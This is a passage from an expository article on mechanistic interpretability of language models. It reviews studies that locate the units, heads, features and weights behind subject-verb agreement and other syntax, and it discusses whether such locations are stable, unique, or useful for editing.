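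### Removing the selected units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then selected units on one half of the pairs, set them to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Units searched | Units removed (1%) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 76,800 | 768 | 4.13 |
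| Llama-3.2-3B | 86,016 | 860 | 3.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 67,584 | 675 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 98,304 | 983 | 5.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87,040 | 870 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 122,880 | 1,228 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 131,072 | 1,310 | 12.72 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average fall would be only 3.9 points. Removing the selected units from DeepSeek did less harm than removing random units did on average across the seven models. How consistently the search selected the same units for a phenomenon had no significant relationship with how much their removal mattered.

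The advantage over random units depends on how many units one removes and what replaces them:

| Share removed | Replacement | Selected units (points) | Random units (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

At 5%, removing random units does almost as much harm, probably because losing so much of the residual stream damages everything the model does. The result of replacing units with the mean is harder to interpret. As Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it, they set all the removed units to the average over every unit in every layer, rather than setting each to its own average. In five of the models this value was almost zero, so the test barely differed from the original. The greater harm from random removal probably comes mostly from the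 other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma. Replacing each unit with its own average would better test whether zero is a misleading replacement.

The experiment gives some evidence that the models, at least Gemma and Mistral, depend on these units. But it tested each set of units only on the phenomenon used to select it, so it doesn't show that the units are specific to that phenomenon.

### Units that different kinds of agreement share

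If the same units recur for different phenomena, the model may treat those phenomena as related. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the selected units for every pair of phenomena. The average overlap between phenomena in the same BLiMP category was 69% for determiner-noun agreement ("these chairs"), 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for anaphor agreement ("the girls saw themselves"). Overlap between these three categories averaged 15–23%, while their overlap with other kinds of grammar averaged 6–8%. No unit in any model appeared in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that these models have no general-purpose syntax units, but that agreement is a real category for them.

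One of their controls complicates this conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. That is only slightly less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word, including a verb with the wrong number.

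Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used Gemma to compare languages. English agreement units overlapped by an average of 10% with Russian ones and 2.2% with Chinese ones, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The Chinese tests cover pronouns and classifiers (words that link a number or determiner to a noun), so they differ from the English ones in content as well as language. For subject-verb agreement in 90 languages, the overlap ranged from none for some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, to 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian. In the 57 languages with complete grammatical data, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units. But Czech and Serbo-Croatian also have similar words and endings, which could produce some of the overlap even if the model represented their syntax separately.

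These comparisons are correlational, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues didn't test the model with only the shared units removed. A direct test would remove the units for "these chairs" and see whether the model still gets "the keys are" right. Even if the model failed, the two kinds of agreement might not share weights, since different weights can produce the same change in the same unit.

### Activation patching on one sentence

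Activation patching tests which components of a model carry a piece of information. It uses a base input, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and a source input that differs only in the property of interest, such as "The key to the cabinet". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the source input and save the output of one component, such as an attention head, at one token.
2. Run the model on the base input, but put the saved output in place of that component's own. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
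3. Measure how much the preference for "are" over "is" has fallen.

A common score is

log { [*p*("are")/*p*("is")] before patching ÷ [*p*("are")/*p*("is")] after patching }.

If "are" is six times as likely as "is" before patching and half as likely afterwards, the score is log(6/0.5) ≈ 2.5. A score of zero means patching did not change the ratio.

The result depends on which token is patched. Replacing the whole residual stream at "keys" right after the embedding has the same effect as changing the word to "key", so a high score there is uninformative. At "cabinet", the same replacement does nothing, because both inputs have the same word in that position. The score at "cabinet" can rise only after attention heads have brought in information about the subject. Researchers can find the layers where this happens and then patch their heads one at a time.

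Patching requires no training, and because its values come from real text, it avoids some of the problems with zeros and learned replacements.

### Attention heads for filler-gap dependencies

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) uses patching to test whether different constructions rely on the same heads and MLP blocks. It studies filler-gap dependencies, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked." The filler "who" is the object of "liked", which leaves a gap after the verb where the object would usually be. The sentence can therefore end after "liked" but can't continue with "her". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence can continue with "her" but can't end after "liked".

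They tested seven such constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"). In Pythia 1B, the largest effects at the last token came from a few attention heads in the middle layers, especially heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, counting from 0. These three heads stood out across the constructions and also had high scores on 20 naturally occurring sentences. The effect of patching the whole residual stream at the last token rose sharply around layer 7. A control task about capital cities showed a different pattern.

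Kumon and Yanaka found similar sharing in two larger Pythia models and in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. Models with more layers handled the dependency in earlier layers. The study locates heads and MLP blocks, but patching a head's output doesn't show which of its weights matter.

Pythia 1B eventually used the same mechanism for embedded questions ("The man knows who ...") and pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is ..."), but saved copies from earlier in training show that this took longer for pseudo-clefts. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in English text. Their residual-stream scores were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000.

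The result was different for negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that usually need a negation, a question or a similar context, as in "No student has liked any ...". Across eight constructions, the important components varied, and so did the layers where information reached the last token. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because the constructions differ in meaning as well as structure. They also had to use a different score, because "some" is grammatical with or without the negation. They measured how patching changed the probability of "any" across the two sentences, instead of comparing "any" with "some". The effect sizes for the two phenomena therefore aren't directly comparable, but the different score doesn't explain why the pattern varied among the constructions with "any" and "ever".

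To test whether the three heads affect grammar more broadly, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by 0.8, 1.2 or 1.5 and ran Pythia 1B on BLiMP. Amplifying the heads improved accuracy on filler-gap sentences or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. In most of the other cases, accuracy rose steadily with the multiplier, with one exception where multiplying by 0.8 gave higher accuracy than leaving the outputs unchanged.

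Accuracy also improved on several other kinds of grammar, including binding, which governs what words like "himself" can refer to, so the heads are useful for syntax but not specific to filler-gap dependencies. For subject-verb agreement, all the improvement came from sentences with a distractor between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. They don't report the effect of amplifying three other heads, so it's unclear how unusual the improvement is. They also amplified the corresponding heads in a Gemma chat model and tested it on HANS, a set of inference problems where syntactic shortcuts lead to wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

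Kumon and Yanaka also compared patching with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction *a* in the activations and swaps only the part of the activation along it:

*f*(*b*) + [(*f*(*s*) − *f*(*b*)) · *a*] *a*,

where *f*(*b*) and *f*(*s*) are a component's outputs on the base and source inputs. Training adjusts *a* until the swap makes the model give the source's answer. On sentences with new vocabulary and new templates, DAS gave quite different results, while ordinary patching gave nearly the same ones as before. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the learned direction had probably overfitted its training sentences, the same risk that arises when a mask learns from labelled examples.

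### Plural nouns and default singular verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for something smaller than a head. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few dozen learned directions:

*h* ≈ *c* + Σ *z*_f · *d*_f.

Each direction *d*_f is called a feature, and *z*_f is its strength in that activation. The autoencoder has thousands of features, but most have zero strength for any given word. A feature can combine many units, so this study locates directions in the activations, not units, heads or weights.

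They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They first looked for features whose strengths for singular and plural subjects barely overlapped. They then patched each feature's strength from one sentence into the other and measured the preference for singular verbs, *B*, over 367 verb pairs. They didn't test only "is" and "are" because a feature that affects those two words might relate more to tense than to number.

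The effect of removing a plural feature is the share of the gap that it closes:

(*B*_patched − *B*_plural) / (*B*_singular − *B*_plural).

If *B* is 2 for the singular sentence and −2 for the plural one, and patching the plural sentence raises *B* to 0, the strength of the effect is 0.5. Swapping singular and plural in the formula gives the effect of adding the feature to a singular subject.

Almost all the noun features Solinsky and Pakhomov found were strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. They infer that the model marks nouns as plural and treats singular as the default. They repeated the search on the embeddings of two larger models. The table gives the effects of the strongest plural feature in each model's embeddings, with the relevant subject in italics.

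| Model | Beginning of sentence | Removing the feature | Adding the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The *dogs* in the park" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | "The *dogs* that the woman sees" | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | "The man that the *dogs*" | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The *dogs* in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | "The *dogs* that the woman sees" | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | "The man that the *dogs*" | 1.10 | 0.37 |
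| Llama-3.1-8B | "The *dogs* in the park" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | "The *dogs* that the woman sees" | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | "The man that the *dogs*" | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, making a plural subject act as singular is easier than the reverse, as expected if singular is the default. In Llama, adding the plural feature has a larger effect than removing it. Singular features are scarce in all three models, but the difference in strength does not replicate across them.

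The autoencoder may also contribute to the scarcity. If most nouns in its training data are singular, its constant *c* can account for much of what they have in common, so only plural nouns require a feature. A language model doesn't have to represent number this way, since the LSTM with number units 776 and 988 had separate units for plural and singular subjects.

The study also offers an explanation for a common agreement error. After "The lawyers that the minister", the verb should be singular because it belongs to "minister". But when the main subject is plural, Pythia-70M copies a feature to every word in the embedded clause, and this feature promotes plural verbs. Removing it from the last token made the model favour singular verbs more. The corresponding singular features have weaker effects, which would explain why "The lawyer that the ministers" causes fewer errors.

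One of the features that promote plural verbs also raises the scores of the plural verbs "sont" (French for "are"), "são" (Portuguese for "are") and "hanno" (Italian for "have"). This fits Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that languages share some agreement units, although the evidence here is a list of words that the feature promotes, not tests in those languages.

Solinsky and Pakhomov couldn't find features that explain how an attention head picks out the subject. In a head that carries plural information to the last token, they removed each feature of the query, the vector that determines where that token attends. Removing a feature weakened the transfer by more than half in about 11.0% of cases, but removing a random direction did so in 11.6%.

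### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching requires a separate run for each component, which becomes slow with tens of thousands of features. A gradient can estimate all the effects at once. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the basic formula as

score = (*h*(*b*) − *h*(*s*)) · ∂ℓ/∂*h*,

where *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) are a component's values on the base and source inputs, and ℓ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The gradient says how quickly ℓ changes when *h* changes slightly, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the source value.

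That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a unit affects ℓ through max(0, *h* − 1), and patching would raise *h* from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at *h* = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at points along the straight line between the two inputs. Here, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the change of 3 gives the true effect of 2.

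On sentences with an embedded subject, Solinsky and Pakhomov's gradient search in Pythia-70M found only one of three important plural-noun features, although patching showed that all three had strong effects. In Gemma and Llama, they patched every embedding feature one by one (16,384 and 32,768 features, respectively) because gradients had missed important ones. They think the gradients had become too small by the time they reached the early layers.

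Arora and colleagues use gradients to train a ranking instead. Each component has a learned score *s*, and at every training step the program draws a random number *k* of components to keep. It sets the mask values to

σ(*s* + *c*_k),

with *c*_k chosen so that they add up to *k*. A component with a mask value below 1 gets a mix of its own value and the value from the source input. Training raises the scores of components that help the model keep its original answer. Because *k* keeps changing, one run ranks the components for subnetworks of every size, without a penalty λ for the researcher to tune. The mask values are fractions during training, but the tests keep or replace each component completely.

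This method significantly outperformed the gradient methods on the main tasks of the MIB benchmark, which don't include subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues added four agreement tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and used them to rank MLP neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features. These are all activations or components that produce activations, so even a reliable ranking wouldn't identify individual weights.

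*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies the heads that carry a subject's number by directly testing whether each is necessary and sufficient at the position where the model predicts the verb. For MLP neurons, it uses a variant of the gradient score, but only to generate hypotheses. This makes sense because an inaccurate estimate does little harm if an intervention follows, although the method can't recover neurons that the gradient score didn't rank highly. The search used sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, and the resulting circuit also worked for other forms of number agreement.

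The same approximation works for weights. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes ℓ by about −*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*, and the training algorithm already computes this gradient for every weight. But the estimate can be inaccurate when zeroing a weight is a large change, and like any test of one weight at a time, it can miss weights that can replace each other.

### Decomposing the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids treating individual weights as the natural parts of a model. Its method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices:

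*W* ≈ Σ *U*_c *V*_cᵀ,

where *U*_c and *V*_c are vectors. Applied to an activation *x*, each piece gives *U*_c(*V*_c · *x*), so it detects one direction and writes another. One piece might detect a plural subject and write a signal that favours "are". If *x* has nothing along *V*_c, the piece contributes nothing for that word. This makes it possible to say which parts of the weights matter for a particular sentence.

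VPD learns pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any one input. The model must also give nearly the same output when any combination of the other pieces is removed. An ordinary mask tests only the removal of all unselected pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of "are" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a mask would discard them, but removing only one has a large effect. VPD searches for harmful removals like this.

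The decomposition is trained without linguistic labels, so it can't learn a grammatical task from the researcher's examples. The study applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of Mistral-7B. The study's most direct syntactic result concerns existential sentences such as "There is a problem" and expletive ones such as "It is raining", where "it" refers to nothing. In layer 1, one piece of the query weights responds to some copula verbs (forms of "be" and similar verbs). This piece and a piece of the key weights together detect "it" followed by a copula. A second key piece interacts with the same query piece and has a largely overlapping role.

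This result locates a syntactic function in the weights, although the function is much narrower than subject-verb agreement. The study also found that the pieces of the attention weights typically span several heads. If this holds for larger models, a head may contain parts of several mechanisms, which a search over whole heads can't separate. That could be one reason amplifying Kumon and Yanaka's three heads affected so many kinds of grammar. Or all those kinds of grammar may depend on the same mechanism. Patching whole heads can't show which explanation is right.

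## Whether a location is stable and unique

One search may find 1% of a model's weights that matter for a property, and a second search, starting from different random numbers, may find another 1% that works just as well. In that case, neither set is the single place where the model encodes the property.

Bayazit and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts. To check whether repeated searches find the same weights, they trained three masks for each of three sets of facts, using a different random seed for each mask. They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in all three masks divided by the number in at least one. The IoU was 3–4% for masks over single weights and 34–44% for neuron masks.

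Random masks would overlap much less. If each mask selects a share *p* of the weights at random, all three contain a given weight with probability *p*³, and at least one contains it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The expected overlap is therefore

*p*³ / (1 − (1 − *p*)³).

The weight masks selected about 1.2% of the weights, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.005%. The neuron masks selected about 4.8% of the neurons, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.08%. Both observed overlaps are several hundred times higher than these values.

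By chance, two masks would share *p*/(2 − *p*) of their combined weights or neurons, or about 0.6% for the weight masks and 2.5% for the neuron masks. Judging by the published sizes of the union and the intersection, two weight masks shared about a tenth of their combined weights, and two neuron masks shared about half of their combined neurons. Two searches therefore agree far more than chance predicts, but roughly four-fifths of the weights in one weight mask are missing from another.

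Masks can also easily overlap more than chance predicts, because they are all densest in the same few matrices. If every weight in a 1.2% mask fell within the same tenth of the model, two masks drawn at random from that tenth would overlap by 6% simply because they share a region. Random masks with the same number of weights in each matrix as the real masks would be a fairer baseline.

The overlap may not have much to do with the particular facts either. Bayazit and colleagues found an overlap of 3.56% between masks for three different sets of facts trained with the same seed, compared with about 3.7% for masks for the same facts trained with different seeds. The shared weights might help GPT-2 express facts of any kind, or using the same seed might have made the masks for different facts more alike. Comparing masks that differ in both facts and seed would help separate these explanations.

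### Removing the union and the intersection

Bayazit and colleagues also removed the weights that all three masks shared, and then the weights that appeared in at least one mask. The table shows the average rise in perplexity.

| Removed set | Share removed (%) | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight mask | 1.2 | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Intersection of three | 0.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
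| Union of three | 3.1 | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| One neuron mask | 4.8 | +396.0 | +22.3 | +4.1 |
| Intersection of three | 2.7 | +63.9 | +3.5 | +2.4 |
| Union of three | 7.2 | +2,743.0 | +86.9 | +6.6 |

Removing the weights common to all three weight masks does almost nothing to the targets, so these weights aren't a core that holds the facts. Their small number can't fully explain this, because removing the weights found by the search without control facts did enormous damage, and they were only 0.2% of the total. Removing the neurons common to all three neuron masks has more effect. But the ratio of target damage to control damage is about 18 to 1, the same as for a single neuron mask, so taking the intersection weakened the removal without making it more selective.

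Different masks can each remove the facts because a computation can be broken at several points. The low overlap between the masks is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 stores spare copies of the facts. If it had two complete copies, a mask that disabled only one of them would have failed.

Removing all three masks together, however, raised perplexity on the target facts about five times as much as removing one, so the masks cannot each have cut the chain completely. Perplexity exaggerates the difference because it grows exponentially with the loss. Calculated from the average perplexities, one mask raises the loss on the target facts by about 1.2 and the union raises it by about 2.5, which is less than the three masks' individual effects added together. If the masks had disabled separate backups for one another, the union should have done more harm than that sum. This rough calculation fits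 better with masks that partly overlap in the computation they weaken.

Removing the union is also much less specific. Bayazit and colleagues note that its side effects are about as large as those of removing an equal number of random weights.

### Halves of the data and separate searches

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reported overlaps of 63–95% between units selected on two halves of the data, far higher than 3–4%. However, the study scored each unit with a fixed formula that had no random starting point. Given enough sentences from the same templates, the two halves will produce nearly the same ranking whether or not the model uses the units. The high overlap therefore shows that the sample of sentences was large enough, but it doesn't rule out that other units could do the same job.

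The two methods also treat duplicates differently. If two units carry the same signal, the formula selects both in both halves, while one mask search may keep only the first unit and the next search only the second. Instability in masks can therefore sometimes reveal that two units are interchangeable.

A location can even be stable without carrying the information in question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small study by a single researcher, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same neuron had the largest effect in all ten questions, and zeroing the selected neurons also had an effect on ten new questions.

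But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same value every time, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model apparently depends on this constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal encodes anything about Paris or Stockholm. In a search for grammatical number, activation patching would show that a unit like this doesn't encode number, because copying its value from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject wouldn't change the verb.

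### Two subgraphs for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternatives. They searched GPT-2 for sets of edges, which are connections that let one head or MLP block read another's output. After finding one set *R* that could perform a task by itself, they repeated the search with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

λ_o (1/|*E*|) Σ σ(*l*_e), summed over the edges *e* in *R*,

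where |*E*| is the number of edges in the model and σ(*l*_e) is the probability of keeping edge *e*.

Li and Janson used a task in which the model must end a sentence with the correct one of two names. They found two sets of edges, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289, that each gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. The two sets shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%.

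The results for grammar were similar. For number agreement of reflexives, the two sets scored 98.0% and 91.3% and overlapped by 5.3%. For agreement between determiners and nouns, they scored 100% and 96.2% and overlapped by 5.8%. Avoiding the first set usually made the second a little less accurate.

These results also show that a subgraph can look necessary under the usual test even though the model contains another subgraph that works. After Chen and colleagues removed either set for the name task, the model got only about 46% of the sentences right. But the edges left after removing the first set include 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second, and those 1,193 are nearly enough to perform the task alone. The other remaining edges may interfere with them. The search also rewards sets whose removal makes the model fail.

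Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches for each task. For reflexive number, with no penalty on reuse, only 26 of the 4,531 edges that appeared in at least one result appeared in all 20. They see this as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so 26 is surprisingly high.

On the name task, 11 shared edges were enough for over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced these to three edges that gave 86.7% accuracy on their own, forming a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the damaged model usually chose the wrong name. Setting the removed edges to zero may also have disrupted the later layers.

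When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, new searches failed on the full task, but separate searches for each of the two possible name orders succeeded. The path is therefore important for handling both orders with one subgraph, but neither order requires it on its own.

Other search methods gave inconsistent results too. A method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients is deterministic, but it selected different edges when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences. A method that tests edges one at a time gave different results depending on the order in which it visited the heads in each layer.

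### Why searches disagree

One reason a location may not be unique is that several parts of a model may do the same job. Yavuz measured this with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from a question about the main character made the model answer "Simba" instead. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, such patches reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

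Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after looking at some of the results, but the pattern makes sense, because many small changes can reverse the choice when the model only slightly prefers "are" to "is". Whether a location looks unique therefore depends partly on how hard the test sentences are.

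Another reason is superposition. A model can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that mixes many units, so each unit serves several features. Suppose a plural subject adds 0.1 to each of 100 units, and the next layer detects a plural when the total reaches 3. Any 30 of the units are then enough. Two searches that each picked 30 at random would share about nine units, or 18% of the units picked by either search. Removing any of these units would also damage the other features that use it.

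Chen and colleagues prove a related result for edges, assuming that the edges' contributions to the output add together. Forty edges have about a trillion subsets. If each edge contributes between −1 and 1, every subset's total lies between −40 and 40, so an interval of width 0.001 contains the totals of about 14 million subsets on average. Many very different subsets must therefore produce nearly the same output, but the model doesn't necessarily rely on all of them equally.

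Models can also compensate for damage. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on GPT-2 that found backup heads, which do little until someone removes the heads that normally copy the right name to the output. In the related Hydra effect, another part of the model takes over when researchers disable an important head or layer. Removing one part can therefore make it seem less important than it normally is. To break the task, researchers may also have to remove the backup, even though the undamaged model hardly uses it.

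Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative subgraphs are different because they are already active in the undamaged model. But they tested each subgraph with about 96% of the edges switched off, which is itself severe damage. A subgraph that works under those conditions may contribute little when the rest of the model is running.

Finally, the training sentences may not distinguish between two properties. If the subject is always the first noun, weights that track the number of the first noun work as well as weights that track the number of the subject, and different searches can find either. Adding sentences that contain "the man that the dogs chase" would distinguish the two.

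The overlap between results also depends on what the search has to preserve. Chen and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, on the name task. The lowest overlap between any two of its results was 6.4% when it had to preserve only the choice between names, but 34% when it had to preserve all of the model's next-word probabilities. The stricter objective narrows the choice of edges, though Chen and colleagues point out that it may do so by keeping edges unrelated to names.

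### Networks small enough to check completely

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit.

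Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that computed XOR perfectly, and the units of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for units that, when intervened on, behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

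The count of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit produces another one that is counted separately. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models perform many tasks with the same weights, which may limit the number of interpretations, but they are also far larger than these networks.

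Researchers can also test a search on a network they built themselves. Tracr, a 2023 tool, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which parts carry out each step. Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind treat only one location as correct and count a different subgraph that also works as an error. A successful search is also easier to interpret in a network built for one program than in a model that learned overlapping mechanisms in training.

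### Where a fact is and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is the location where a search finds it stored. The test used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact with Causal Tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle is. Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Causal Tracing then restores the original MLP outputs at one token, in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is

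(0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix, to make the model output a false statement instead. Edits in layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

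Edits averaged over 96% of the maximum possible change in every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest, so there was little else for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other models, editing methods and measures of success. They also designed an editing task that more closely resembled Causal Tracing. Tracing did help predict success on that task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

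Causal Tracing may still find the right place. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information that came from another.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in reverse, where edits succeeded in places that had no special connection to the behaviour. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, answer more truthfully. They used linear probes to pick out the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads worked much better than adding one to 16 random heads, which looked like good evidence that these were the right heads to edit.

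They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and nearly as well as an edit that could use every head. When they edited one head at a time, five of 24 randomly chosen heads worked about as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had high probing accuracy.

The edits were less local than this suggests. An edit could write only through the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer, so it could use information from the other heads. Still, Wang and Veitch give a good reason to distrust learned interventions as evidence of location. The same doubt applies to the learned values that flipped verbs in the LSTM. It applies less to removing weights, because removal can't write a new answer into the model.

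### Stable layers and heads

Searches that select different individual weights may still select the same layers and heads. Across three seeds and three sets of facts, Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks were densest in layers 7 and 12 of GPT-2 small (counting from 1), particularly in head 10 of layer 7 and heads 1 and 9 of layer 12. The masks were always denser in the matrix *W*_V than in *W*_Q or *W*_K, which suggests that they interfere mainly with what the heads copy rather than where they attend.

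The choice of layers is less convincing, because layers 7 and 12 are the first and last that Bayazit and colleagues searched. Layer 7 might stand out only because the search excluded lower layers. The same heads also recurred for all three sets of facts, so they may be used for factual statements in general. For grammatical number, one would want heads that recur across seeds but not in searches for an unrelated property.

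Larger parts aren't always more stable, either. Some of Chen and colleagues' subgraphs for the name task had very different numbers of connections to the MLP blocks in the middle layers. The subgraphs were more alike in the early layers.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction or control. Yavuz's 12 neurons partly meet this standard. When Yavuz reworded a question, the ranking of the 4,095 non-empty subsets of these neurons by effect barely changed (typical correlation 0.97–0.98). On other questions, the same 12 neurons usually had only a small effect. Someone who knew about these neurons could therefore predict which questions they would affect, even though a different group might have worked as well.
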